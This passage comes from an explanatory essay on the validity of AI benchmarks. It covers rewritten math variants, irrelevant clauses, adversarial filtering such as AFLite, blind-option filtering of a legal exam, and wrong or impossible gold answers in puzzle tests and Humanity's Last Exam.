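| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | 0.239 |
| Gemma-2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.081 |
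| Gemma-2-9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.046 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.013 |
| Gemma-7B-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.133 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.207 |

Controlling for number size made four of the eight drops non-significant, but did not fully explain each one. The odds ratio for Gemma-2B rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to cross the significance threshold. A large part of the effect disappeared only for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral.

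Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated this objection. They say they kept the ranges close to the originals and widened them only to get enough variants, and that good models rarely fail at sums of this size. In Gemma-2-9B-it's written solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But small differences like this add up over several steps. If a solution has four equations and any error spoils the answer, those rates give accuracies of 95.7% and 93.4%, a difference of more than two points. Weaker models lose more. For the toy template, the ICLR Blogposts critique estimated that arithmetic errors on the larger numbers would alone lower Phi-3.5-mini's score by 4.5 points, but Llama 3 8B Instruct's by only 0.8.

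### What the larger numbers did not explain

Długosz and colleagues also changed the eight worked examples in the prompt. In two of the new formats, the model writes a short Python program and the computer does the arithmetic. Phi-2 had lost 20 points on the variants with the original prompt. It now scored 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants in one format, and 66.0% and 63.8% in the other. It could evidently plan solutions to the rewritten problems about as well as to the originals. Arithmetic is the most likely cause of the earlier drop, but the original prompt also led Phi-2 to return many empty answers.

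Learned patterns are a better explanation for Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, and the 2024 interpretation may well be right for these two models. Larger numbers didn't significantly affect either model under the original prompt, and neither had a significant drop under any other prompt. When the examples set out the given quantities and the goal under headings, Mathstral's drop shrank from 6.9 points to 0.3. The original examples are the standard ones for GSM8K, so they may have prompted the models to recall familiar solutions.

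The other explanations are less certain. Gemma-2B's drop disappeared when the examples had headings, which Długosz and colleagues take as a sign that it has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object. But the gap closed mostly because the model got worse at the original questions. Compared with reworded examples without headings, its score on the originals fell from 21% to 12%, while its score on the variants rose only from 10.9% to 14.5%. Llama 3 8B often returned nothing under the reworded prompts, so they don't help much to explain its drop.

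Even a single wrong answer can be hard to classify, because it can contain more than one kind of mistake. On the variant with 238 toys, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 made an arithmetic mistake when it added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then made a mistake that wasn't arithmetic when it subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and declared the problem impossible.

### When is a clause irrelevant?

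The ICLR Blogposts critique found that the drop on GSM-NoOp was statistically significant for all 25 models, so luck can't explain it. That leaves open whether a careful reader would agree that the added clauses don't affect the answer.

In some published examples, the model is plainly wrong. One problem lists current prices, mentions that they were 10% lower last year because of inflation, and asks what Liam should pay now. The correct answer is $291, but o1-preview applied last year's prices and answered $261.90. Another problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but a reader might reasonably wonder why the question makes it a condition.

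Mirzadeh and colleagues never released the GSM-NoOp data, so nobody can count how many items are like the second one. Researchers who repeated the experiment in March 2026 had Claude Opus 4.6 write new clauses for 1,000 of the ordinary variants, and 945 were usable. They then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause was truly irrelevant, and it approved only 117 (12.4%). With all the clauses included, scores dropped about as much as in 2024. On the 117 approved items, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between zero and two points, indistinguishable from no loss.

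That suggests that ambiguity caused much of the drop in the replication, but not necessarily in the original test, whose clauses may have been better. A set of 117 items is also small enough that a score of 95% has a margin of error of about ±4 points. A real loss of a few points could therefore go unnoticed, but a loss of 30 points would not.

The judging is the weakest part. Claude Opus 4.6 also judged the clauses and approved 36% of them, while GPT-5.5 approved 12%. Agreement between the two auditors was poor, with a *κ* of 0.32, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Much of the disagreement may come from GPT-5.5 being stricter, since *κ* could not exceed about 0.40 with those approval rates. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection.

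A more serious problem is that both auditors are language models. A model that wrongly treats a clause as relevant will label it ambiguous, and the audit will then remove the very items that models get wrong. One rejected clause said that three baskets in a basketball game had turned out to be worth two points instead of three, which could change the answer. Another gave a sale price from the previous month, which most people would ignore. Treating that price as relevant is very similar to o1-preview's mistake about inflation. People would have to judge the clauses to separate those that are really ambiguous from those that only mislead models.

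### Changing one thing at a time

An added clause makes a problem longer, usually adds a number, and may suggest an extra calculation. Qu and Gomes (2026) used control clauses to separate these effects in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. One kind was as long as the NoOp clause but contained no digits. Another was also as long as the NoOp clause and used the same digits in a neutral description. The table shows how many points each kind of clause took off the scores of three models that wrote out their reasoning.

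| Added clause | Llama 3.3 70B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, no digits | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Neutral, same digits | 5.2 | 7.6 | 2.1 |
| NoOp | 17.1 | 30.3 | 15.6 |

Extra length made almost no difference. The digits lowered scores by two to eight points, and the meaning of the NoOp clause lowered them by a further 12 to 23. The controls can't show whether this further drop comes from distraction or ambiguity, because both depend on what the clause means. Qu and Gomes chose clauses plausible enough to distract, which may favor ambiguous ones, and they checked only a sample of the finished problems by hand.

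Another approach is to generate the distractions along with the problem. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (2025) starts from a graph of which quantities depend on which others. The quantities outside the path to the answer become the distractions, and a program turns the whole graph into a story. The size of the graph sets the difficulty, and the amount of distraction is set separately. The gold answer can't depend on a distracting quantity, though someone still has to check that the wording makes this clear.

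For the ordinary variants, a fairer rewrite would draw numbers from ranges that include the original values, and researchers would compare *γ* across the two sets before testing any model. Testing variants that change only the names and letting the model use a calculator would help separate memorisation from arithmetic. For added clauses, several people who haven't seen the gold answer should solve each problem with and without the clause. If the clause changes their answers, the item is ambiguous or hard for people too. Researchers should also report scores on the rejected items, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rejections.

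The number of templates matters more than the number of variants. Suppose that rewriting affects all templates equally. With *T* templates and *V* variants of each, the standard error of the average change is roughly

*s* × √((1 + 1/*V*) / *T*),

where *s* is the typical variation in a model's result between versions of the same question. The 1 stands for the single original question, and more variants can't reduce it. For Phi-3.5-mini, the 2024 results imply that *s* is about 34 points. With 100 templates and 50 variants of each, the margin of error is ±6.7 points, more than the 5.9-point drop that started the argument. Spreading the same 5,000 variants over 1,000 templates would reduce it to ±2.3.

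## Is a test still fair after the items that models solve are removed?

Rewriting can make a test harder by accident, but many benchmark makers raise the difficulty on purpose. They run models on candidate items and delete or change the ones the models get right, a method called adversarial filtering. They do this because an item that a model solves may contain a shortcut nobody would think to look for, and because a test that current models already pass leaves no room to measure better ones. LAMBADA's automatic filter and the pruning of VSI-Bench are both examples.

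The name "adversarial filtering" comes from *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018), a test in which a model reads a video caption and chooses what happens next from four endings. For each caption, a language model wrote 1,023 possible wrong endings. The researchers repeatedly trained a group of simple classifiers on 80% of the items to tell real endings from machine-written ones, then replaced the wrong endings that the classifiers spotted in the other 20% with ones that fooled them. The classifiers' accuracy fell from about 60% to near chance. On the finished test, people scored 88% and the best models scored below 60%.

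The language model BERT soon reached 86.7% on SWAG. Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, found that it could score 74.8% from the endings alone. SWAG's filter had removed the patterns that its own simple classifiers could find but left others that BERT could use. HellaSwag repeated the procedure with BERT as the filter and a better language model writing the endings. People scored 95.6% on it and BERT 47.3%. Chandak and colleagues later found that a small model trained on the endings alone can score 87%, so the second filter also left patterns that a model could use.

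### The AFLite algorithm

SWAG's method requires a program that can keep producing new wrong options. *WinoGrande* (Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues, 2019) introduced AFLite, which deletes whole items instead, so it works on any set of questions with fixed answers. WinoGrande's items ask which of two people or things a sentence refers to. In one, Robert gets up at nine and Samuel at six, and the model has to say who had less time to get ready for school.

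AFLite works as follows:

1. Train a language model on a small part of the data and set that part aside. Use the model to turn every remaining item into a list of numbers.
2. Split the items at random into two parts. Train a simple linear classifier on one part to predict the gold answers from the numbers, and record its predictions for the other part. Do this 64 times with different splits.
3. Give each item a *predictability score*, the share of its recorded predictions that were correct.
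4. Delete the items with the highest scores, up to a fixed number (500 for WinoGrande), but only those that score at least 0.75.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the remaining items. Stop when fewer than 500 reach 0.75, or when too few items remain to train on.

If an item was held out of training in 32 splits and the classifiers got it right in 28 of them, its score is 0.875 and AFLite may delete it. A high score means that the classifiers could predict the item's answer from what they learned from other items.

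AFLite reduced WinoGrande from about 47,000 items to 12,282. Sakaguchi and colleagues then compared items whose correct answer was the first option with items whose correct answer was the second, using the main dimension of their numerical representations. They measured the difference between the two groups with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 2.53 before filtering, 2.51 after random deletion and 0.12 after AFLite, so making the data set smaller doesn't remove the pattern by itself. But the representations came from RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, and AFLite had used the same representations to choose which items to delete. The result is therefore weak evidence about patterns that another model could find.

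Some of the patterns that filtering removes may also be part of the ability being tested. AFLite deleted an item about a monkey that loved playing with balls and ignored blocks "because he found them exciting". AFLite's makers regard this as a bias, since "loved" and "exciting" are both positive words and a model can answer by matching them. But knowing that animals play with what excites them is also common sense.

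### What a random subset can and can't show

Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied AFLite to SNLI, the sentence-pair benchmark whose hypotheses often give away the label. Filtering left 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs. Since a model trained on less data usually does worse, the researchers also trained models on a random subset of the same size.

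| Solver | All of SNLI | Random subset | Filtered by AFLite |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
| BERT | 91.3% | 87.6% | 57.0% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

RoBERTa's score fell by 30 points. Judging by the random subset, 4.3 of those points came from the smaller training set and the other 25.7 from the choice of items. Repeating the filtering also contributed to the drop, since RoBERTa still scored 72.1% when the researchers deleted the same number of items in one pass with a single model.

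The random subset can't show why the chosen items are harder. People also scored 10.3 points lower on them, even though people don't depend on the benchmark's training data. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may delete items that are simply easy. In one deleted pair, the premise describes a little girl with a hat, and the hypothesis is that she is wearing a hat. AFLite kept a pair whose premise is about an older gentleman speaking at a podium and whose hypothesis is "A man giving a speech". Its gold label is neutral, but many people would say that the hypothesis follows.

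There is good evidence that AFLite removes shortcuts from training data. In one part of HANS, a separate test, the hypothesis shares its words with the premise but doesn't follow from it. RoBERTa scored 88.4% on that part after training on all of SNLI, 94.1% after training on a third filtered by AFLite, and 56.6% after training on a random third. A test set, however, must also allow a fair comparison between models.

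### How a filter can favor one model over another

Suppose two models each solve 800 of 1,000 candidate questions, and 120 of the questions they fail are the same. The makers delete the 800 that the first model solved. On the remaining 200, the first model scores zero and the second gets 80 right, or 40%. The models did equally well on the full set, so the 40-point gap comes entirely from which one the makers used as the filter. A close relative of the first model would share more of its failures and so score between zero and 40%.

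Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured this effect with 18 language models on two inference benchmarks, SNLI and MultiNLI (MNLI), and two multiple-choice tests of common sense, Cosmos QA and SocialIQA. They changed AFLite so that its classifiers learned only from training items and then filtered the test items separately. They used each of the 18 models in turn as the filter, then tested all 18 on every filtered set.

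They also took the unfiltered test as a control, which showed how filtering affected the scores, the ranking and the items.

Stronger filters lowered the scores of nearly all the models. On unfiltered MNLI, most scored between 80% and 90%. After filtering with the strongest model, a large version of DeBERTa, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. On the two common-sense tests, most models stayed well above chance.

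The models' ranking also changed from one filter to the next, most of all on SNLI and MNLI. A model used as the filter usually ranked several places lower on the resulting test than on the unfiltered one, and never ranked higher.

The filters also tended to keep items that human labelers disagreed on. Five people had labeled each SNLI and MNLI test item, and the gold label is the one that at least three of them chose. They agreed strongly on the items that the filter deleted in the first round, and the stronger the filter, the less they agreed on the items that remained. Phang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the remaining items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. In any case, comparisons between models then depend on the items whose gold answers are least certain.

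Phang and colleagues point out that chance, rather than an unfair filter, could explain some of the changes in ranking. If a filter leaves only very hard items, every model is close to guessing, and their order depends on luck. Suppose 1,000 items remain and 18 models score between 35% and 45%. Neighboring models are then about 0.6 points apart on average, while each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so many of them would swap ranks on a new sample of equally hard items.

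But luck doesn't explain the penalty for the filtering model. Luck can only move the first-place model down, whereas it should move a model in the middle of the table up about as often as down. Adversarial NLI gives similar evidence on a smaller scale. Its item writers tried to fool RoBERTa in the second and third rounds. Among models trained on SNLI and MNLI, most scored at about chance on those rounds, but RoBERTa's large version scored well below chance.

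A model can lose points to its own filter and still come first, as BERT may have done on HellaSwag. BERT led an older model by about 28 points on SWAG. On HellaSwag, which was filtered with BERT, it still got the highest score but led the older model by only 14. This comparison is rough because the two tests use partly different texts. After the filtering, people also replaced some wrong endings that sounded too plausible, which raised BERT's score.

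### Filtering with many models

Using several models as the filter should spread the penalty. *ProactiveBench* (2026), a test of proactiveness in models that read images, uses 22 models from ten families to find items that give away the answer in the first turn. It argues that the filter won't affect future models because they will all face the same data. But the two equally good models above also faced the same data, so that alone doesn't make the filter fair. The better argument is that the 22 models share few failures that a new model would avoid. Phang and colleagues note that even a varied group of filter models would select too many disputed items.

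Whether deleting items can change the ranking of models also depends on the rule for deletion. *Hierarchical Compression of Vision-Language Model Benchmarks* (2026) deletes items from 43 benchmarks if every model it evaluated gets full marks on them. This can't change the ranking of those models on a benchmark, since each loses the same number of points. A second rule deletes items on which models score at least two thirds on average without the image. That rule can change the ranking, because some models gain more from such items than others. Together, the two rules remove 30% of 386,324 items. The paper keeps items that every model fails, since later models may solve them.

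### Filtering out only what models answer blind

The second of those rules avoids one problem with AFLite. A model that answers without seeing the question or the image hasn't done the whole task, so deleting the items it solves should remove fewer that are merely easy. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) tested whether a blind filter built with one model also works against others.

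The items were 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for candidates to Ukraine's appeal courts, published with official answers in 2024. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 answered each item eight times, seeing only the four options, in a new random order each time. Ovcharov deleted every item that Haiku got right at least five times. By the binomial formula, someone guessing at random would do that on 2.7% of items.

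Haiku was clearly not guessing on many of the items. It answered 1,419 of the 11,990 items correctly all eight times, while a guesser would be expected to do so on only 0.2. It answered 3,517 items wrong all eight times, compared with about 1,200 for a guesser, so the options in those items must have drawn it toward a wrong answer.

The filter kept 8,128 items, and Haiku's blind score on them was 0.204, below the chance level of 0.25. This is a sign of one-sided selection, in which the filter deleted items where Haiku's preferences led it to the gold answer and kept those where they led it to a wrong one.

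OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which had no part in the filtering, chose the right option on 51.5% of the kept items without seeing the questions.

### Separating position habits from content

The filter shuffled the options, but the later tests showed them in their published order, where A is correct on 29.0% of the kept items and D on 22.3%. A model that favors A can therefore beat chance without reading anything. If *q*ⱼ is the share of answers in which the model picks position *j*, and *g*ⱼ is the share of gold answers in that position, its habit alone would earn

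Σ *q*ⱼ*g*ⱼ.

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B picked A 92% of the time, and A was correct on 29% of items. Those picks alone give an expected score of 0.92 × 0.29 = 0.267, and its picks of the other positions bring the total to 0.287. Its actual score was 0.292, so almost none of it came from the content of the options. The last column of the table is each model's blind score minus the score expected from how often it picks each position, with small differences due to rounding.

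| Model | Blind score on kept items | Earned by position habit | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 0.515 | 0.250 | +0.265 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.493 | 0.253 | +0.240 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.349 | 0.244 | +0.105 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.320 | 0.238 | +0.081 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.257 | 0.242 | +0.015 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.292 | 0.287 | +0.005 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (the filter) | 0.204 | 0.247 | −0.043 |

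Twelve other models had an excess between −0.014 and +0.031. The filter therefore worked on most models but failed on four of the stronger ones.

Ovcharov checked three models in a second way, on 400 of the kept items, by putting the gold answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy with the gold answer in position *j* is just *q*ⱼ, the rate at which it picks that position. These rates add up to 1, so the four accuracies average 0.25, however strong the model's position preference. Sonnet 4.6 has a very strong preference, getting 12% right when the gold answer was at A and 65% when it was at D, but its four accuracies averaged 0.36. GPT-5.6 averaged 0.50. Amazon's Nova Pro averaged 0.27, which is within the margin of error of chance.

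### What the stronger models found in the options

The filter removed items that other models could also often answer without the questions. On a sample of 200 deleted items, 11 of the 12 other models tested in August scored between 0.52 and 0.79 without the questions. But GPT-5.6 could also answer many items that Haiku could not, and no filter based on Haiku's successes would have caught those.

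Memorisation is one possible reason, since the exam had been public for two years. Ovcharov tested for this by hiding a wrong option, whose wording can't be worked out from the law, and asking models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro came close to the exact wording in 8.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 in 6.4%, so they may have seen some items. However, they didn't answer those items correctly blind more often than the rest. Ovcharov did not run this test on GPT-5.6, whose result is the most striking.

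The options suggest a better explanation. One question asks what a child under 14 may legally do alone. The gold answer is to perform minor everyday transactions, and a wrong option replaces "minor" with "various". Someone who knows the civil code can recognise the real rule without seeing the question. As with the biology questions in WMDP, a high blind score here probably reflects real knowledge of the subject. It still shows that the exam often fails to test whether a model can apply the law to the question.

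Ovcharov acknowledges that this evidence comes from one exam and one filtering model. But the same pattern appears in MMMU-Pro, where newer models can still answer nearly half of the questions left after filtering without seeing the images. Ovcharov advises benchmark makers to filter with models from several companies and accept that fewer items will remain.

### Changing the options instead

Ovcharov also tried to repair the items by replacing their wrong options with the correct answers to other questions, so that every option stated real law. On 197 items, Sonnet 4.6's blind score fell from 0.386 to 0.168. Its score with the question visible fell only from 0.792 to 0.746, so most of the items were still answerable.

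The new set seems less exploitable than the old one, though Ovcharov considers them equally exploitable because a solver could do the opposite of what the model suggests. With four options, a solver that avoids the model's choice and picks at random among the other three would be right (1 − 0.168)/3 = 27.7% of the time, less than three points above chance. Still, a score so far below 0.25 means that the new options steer the model away from the gold answer, and a trained classifier might learn to use that. Wrong options written by Sonnet 4.6 were no better. Sonnet scored 0.381 blind on the items with those options and 0.274 on the original versions, although with only 113 items the difference could be chance.

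LEXam, a benchmark built from Swiss university law exams, didn't have this problem. All 1,655 of its four-option questions list several statements and then offer options such as "i and iii". Without the statements, the options contain no information about the law. GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 0.228 when shown only the options, and 0.808 and 0.642 when also shown the questions. The two exams also differ in country and language, but the format gives a clear reason why this kind of guessing fails. Benchmark makers who can use it don't need a blind filter to prevent such guessing, though they still have to check for other shortcuts, such as one combination being correct too often.

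### Recovering the score on the original items

If a test has become harder because it contains more difficult items, it may be possible to calculate what a model would have scored on the original mix. Mehrbakhsh, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2023), in *Adversarial Benchmark Evaluation Rectified by Controlling for Difficulty*, do this by sorting items into bands of difficulty. If *p*(*h*) is the share of items in band *h* and *a*(*h*) is the model's accuracy on them, its overall accuracy is

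Σ *p*(*h*) × *a*(*h*).

Making a test harder changes the shares *p*(*h*). To undo this, one can measure *a*(*h*) on the harder test and multiply it by the original test's shares.

Suppose a test has 700 easy items and 300 hard ones, and its makers keep all the hard items and a random 100 of the easy ones. A model that gets 90% of the easy items and 40% of the hard ones right scores 52.5% on the new test, but 75% on the original mix (0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 40%).

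Mehrbakhsh and colleagues tried this on three sets of small images. They measured each image's difficulty by how often earlier models got it wrong, and divided the images into five bands. They then built harder sets by adding many of the most difficult images, trained networks on those sets, and compared the calculated scores with the measured ones.

| Images and network | Harder set | Calculated for original mix | Measured on original mix |
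|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, simple network | 70.9% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| Everyday objects, convolutional network | 69.1% | 76.4% | 76.7% |
| Clothing, simple network | 57.3% | 74.3% | 75.1% |
| Clothing, simple network, equal numbers of each type among the added images | 65.4% | 78.8% | 75.0% |

The first three calculated scores are within a point of the measured ones, but the fourth is off by nearly four points. The researchers had added equal numbers of hard images of each type of clothing, so the hard images in the new set were not typical of those in the original.

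The method works only if the items in each band of the harder test are like a random sample of the original items in that band. Most adversarial filters don't meet this condition. AFLite tries to delete every highly predictable item, which may leave no easy band to measure. A filter based on one model keeps the items in each band that this model happens to fail, so the model's accuracy in every band comes out too low.

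Benchmark makers can meet the condition by rating difficulty with a varied group of older models, keeping a random sample from every difficulty band, and publishing each band's share of the original pool. They need to keep enough easy items. In the example above, the recovered score has a margin of error of about ±4 points with 100 easy items and ±9 with 20. If the deleted items still exist, the simplest solution is to run new models on a random sample of the unfiltered pool.

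### Difficulty and validity need separate evidence

Some benchmark makers now say explicitly that filtering can show only that questions are difficult. For *KMMMU*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2026) started with 68,214 Korean exam questions, each with an image. They ran four models in sequence and removed the questions each one solved, which left 3,466, or 5%. As evidence that the questions were valid, they relied on the exams' official answers and on five Korean reviewers who had compared the digitized questions with the originals.

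Lee and colleagues also checked whether filtering had changed the content by comparing numerical representations of the question texts before and after. The distributions stayed similar (KL divergences of 0.12 to 0.15), which suggests that the mix of topics had not shifted much. But this comparison can't detect a bias against particular models. On a harder subset of 627 questions, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 52.4% and GPT-5 scored 30.6%. The subset came from questions that three models had failed, including GPT-5-nano, a smaller version of GPT-5, so the selection may have lowered GPT-5's score. Gemini 3 Pro may have lost points too, because two older Gemini models had helped to filter the full set. Lee and colleagues describe the subset as a stress test relative to the models used to select it. Without scores on the unfiltered questions, nobody can tell how much of the 22-point gap comes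 from the selection.

The reviewers checked the questions before the filtering, which concentrates any mistakes they missed. Suppose 0.5% of the 68,214 questions, or 341, had a wrong gold answer. A model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong, so the question stays in. Nearly all 341 would remain after filtering with all four models and make up almost 10% of the final test, so the questions left after the last filter are the ones that most need checking. Humanity's Last Exam also screened its questions with leading models, and reviewers have found many wrong gold answers in it.

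## If every model fails an item, is the item hard or broken?

Faulty items are overrepresented among those that models fail, even if nobody filters the benchmark. A strong model solves most of the sound items, but its ability rarely helps it score when the gold answer is wrong, and never when the item has no solution.

Suppose that 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items are broken, and that a strong model solves 90% of the 950 sound ones. It fails 95 sound items and all 50 broken ones. Broken items are then 5% of the benchmark but 50 of the 145 failures, or 34%. In general, if *b* is the share of broken items and *f* is the share of sound items that the model fails, Bayes' rule gives

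P(broken | failed) = *b* / (*b* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

The table shows how the result changes as models improve, with *b* fixed at 5%.

| Sound items the model fails | Its score | Broken share of its failures |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.5% | 6% |
| 50% | 47.5% | 10% |
| 10% | 85.5% | 34% |
| 2% | 93.1% | 72% |

The same 50 items are broken in every row. They hardly matter while models score 10%, but they cause most of the failures once models score above 90%.

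Items that several models fail are even more likely to be broken. If two models each fail 10% of the sound items and their failures are unrelated, both fail only 1% of the sound items, and 84% of the items that both fail are broken. Real models tend to fail the same hard items, so the true figure for two such models would be between 34% and 84%.

Unsolved items are therefore the best place to look for faults. In the example, a reviewer who checks the 145 failures finds all 50 broken items. But reviewing only failures biases the results, because correcting the gold answer on an item that a model failed can raise the model's score but can't lower it. Models also get credit for some wrong answers, either because they make the same mistake as the item's author or because they have memorised a wrong published answer. To catch those, reviewers need to check a random sample of the passes too.

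### Puzzles with no solution

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. They made each puzzle harder by adding pieces. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size, and the researchers concluded that the models' reasoning ability does not generalise past that point.

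In one of the puzzles, River Crossing, equal numbers of actors and agents had to cross a river in a small boat. No actor could be with someone else's agent, on a bank or in the boat, unless the actor's own agent was there too. The boat held two people when there were two or three pairs, and three people when there were more. A program checked the model's list of crossings.

This puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three. According to a rule that *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier mathematical work, a boat for four or more is always enough, but a smaller boat for *k* people can get at most 2*k* − 1 pairs across, which is five when *k* = 3. The first version of the Apple paper included larger puzzles anyway and counted every answer to them as a failure.

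A simple program could have quickly shown that no permitted series of crossings gets all six pairs across. The 12 people and the boat are each on one of two banks, so there are only 2¹³ = 8,192 arrangements to search. Asking for a reference solution would also have exposed the problem, since nobody could have written one.

### A joke with a valid point in it

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) pointed out the impossible puzzles in June 2025. Many people learned of the mistake from this paper, though it wasn't meant seriously. Anthropic's Claude Opus did most of the writing and, according to a note in the paper, would have been first author if the hosting site's rules had allowed it.

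According to The Decoder, Lawsen intended the paper as a joke full of errors and found it "kind of scary" when it went viral. In *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Kellogg (2025) quotes Lawsen's explanation that so many readers missed the satire because, as a researcher had told Lawsen, conference reviewers regularly see submissions of about this quality. Shin (2025) led a journal club that discussed Lawsen's paper as the work of Anthropic researchers, and published a correction that November.

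None of this affects the point about River Crossing, which anyone can verify and which Lawsen, not Claude, had noticed. But Lawsen goes too far in writing that models scored zero for correctly recognising that the puzzles were unsolvable. The grading gave no credit for that answer, but Lawsen quotes no model that gave it.

Lawsen's objection to another puzzle, Tower of Hanoi, is weaker. The solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, using a third peg as needed and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *N* disks takes at least 2^*N* − 1 moves, so the answers soon become long. Lawsen estimates ten tokens (pieces of words) per move, so 12 disks take about 41,000 tokens and 13 take about 82,000. Most of the tested models could write at most 64,000.

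But the models began to fail at seven or eight disks, when the answer takes only about 1,300 to 2,600 tokens. The comment's first version put the limit at about seven disks by assuming that models write out the full list of moves again at every step. The revised version accepts that they don't, and suggests instead that models choose to stop early. Shojaee and colleagues reply that with eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move comes at around the 40th, which looks more like a mistake than a decision to stop early.

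In a small number of trials, Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always got it right. This shows that the models knew the method, but it is weaker evidence that they could work it out themselves. Shojaee and colleagues argue that such programs are so common that the models have probably seen them in training.

### What remained of the River Crossing result

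In the revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say larger puzzles need a boat that holds four, which changes the structure of the problem, but they don't acknowledge that the puzzles they removed were impossible. They also say their finding stands, because most models' scores had already collapsed at three pairs, when the solution takes only 11 crossings. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went wrong after about four crossings on the three-pair puzzle, although it almost always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves.

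This reply is sound but limited. The puzzle with three pairs and a two-person boat is solvable, and the models failed it. The impossible puzzles were all larger than the size at which most models had already collapsed, so removing them does not change that size. But the paper does lose its evidence from those puzzles, where a score of zero was certain from the start.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the experiment in July 2025, using only solvable puzzles and a different model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten runs of each puzzle. They report that it "effortlessly" solved puzzles with as many as 100 pairs. But these puzzles required no planning because the boat held four. A solver can send two complete pairs across, bring one pair back, and repeat, so no actor is ever without an agent. This method takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs.

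Among the smaller puzzles, Gemini had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two, so the early collapse in the Apple paper was a weakness of particular models, not of reasoning models in general. Gemini struggled most with four and especially five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. Difficulty in River Crossing depends on how tight the constraints are, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of it.

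Gemini still failed Tower of Hanoi at about eight disks when the researchers kept each answer short by asking for only a few moves at a time. So although another puzzle in the Apple paper had impossible items, Tower of Hanoi revealed a real weakness in the models of 2025.

Impossible items are easy to overlook, even for people looking for them. In their discussion, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues explain why puzzles with more than five pairs and a three-person boat are easier than the puzzle with exactly five, even though the larger puzzles have no solution by their own rule.

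### Wrong gold answers in Humanity's Last Exam

A program can prove that a river-crossing puzzle is impossible. But for most benchmarks, people have to work through the items themselves, which is slow when the items are too hard for the best models.

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 questions in more than 100 subjects. According to Epoch AI, nearly 1,000 experts wrote them, competing for $500,000 in prizes. HLE's makers screened out questions that leading models could answer, so even an easy question could get in if its gold answer was wrong. When HLE came out in early 2025, Scale AI, one of its two makers, reported that models answered fewer than 10% of the questions correctly.

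Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, reviewed the whole set. Outside experts judged each question, its gold answer and the published solution separately, and several models tried each question eight times. A second group of experts weighed this evidence and passed 668 questions unchanged. For faulty questions that seemed repairable, two independent teams proposed corrections and the second group settled on a final version. This produced 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 are uncertain, because the experts disagreed or lacked the specialist knowledge to decide.

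For many of the 1,143 questions, the revision changed only the published solution, which plays no part in grading, so a revised question didn't necessarily have a wrong gold answer. The table gives scores on the text-only questions, first for the whole set and then for the questions whose wording or gold answer changed.

| Model | Whole set, original | Whole set, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
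|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues summarise the gain on the whole set as 7 to 10 points, though DeepSeek gained 11.5. The faults had lowered every model's score without changing the ranking.

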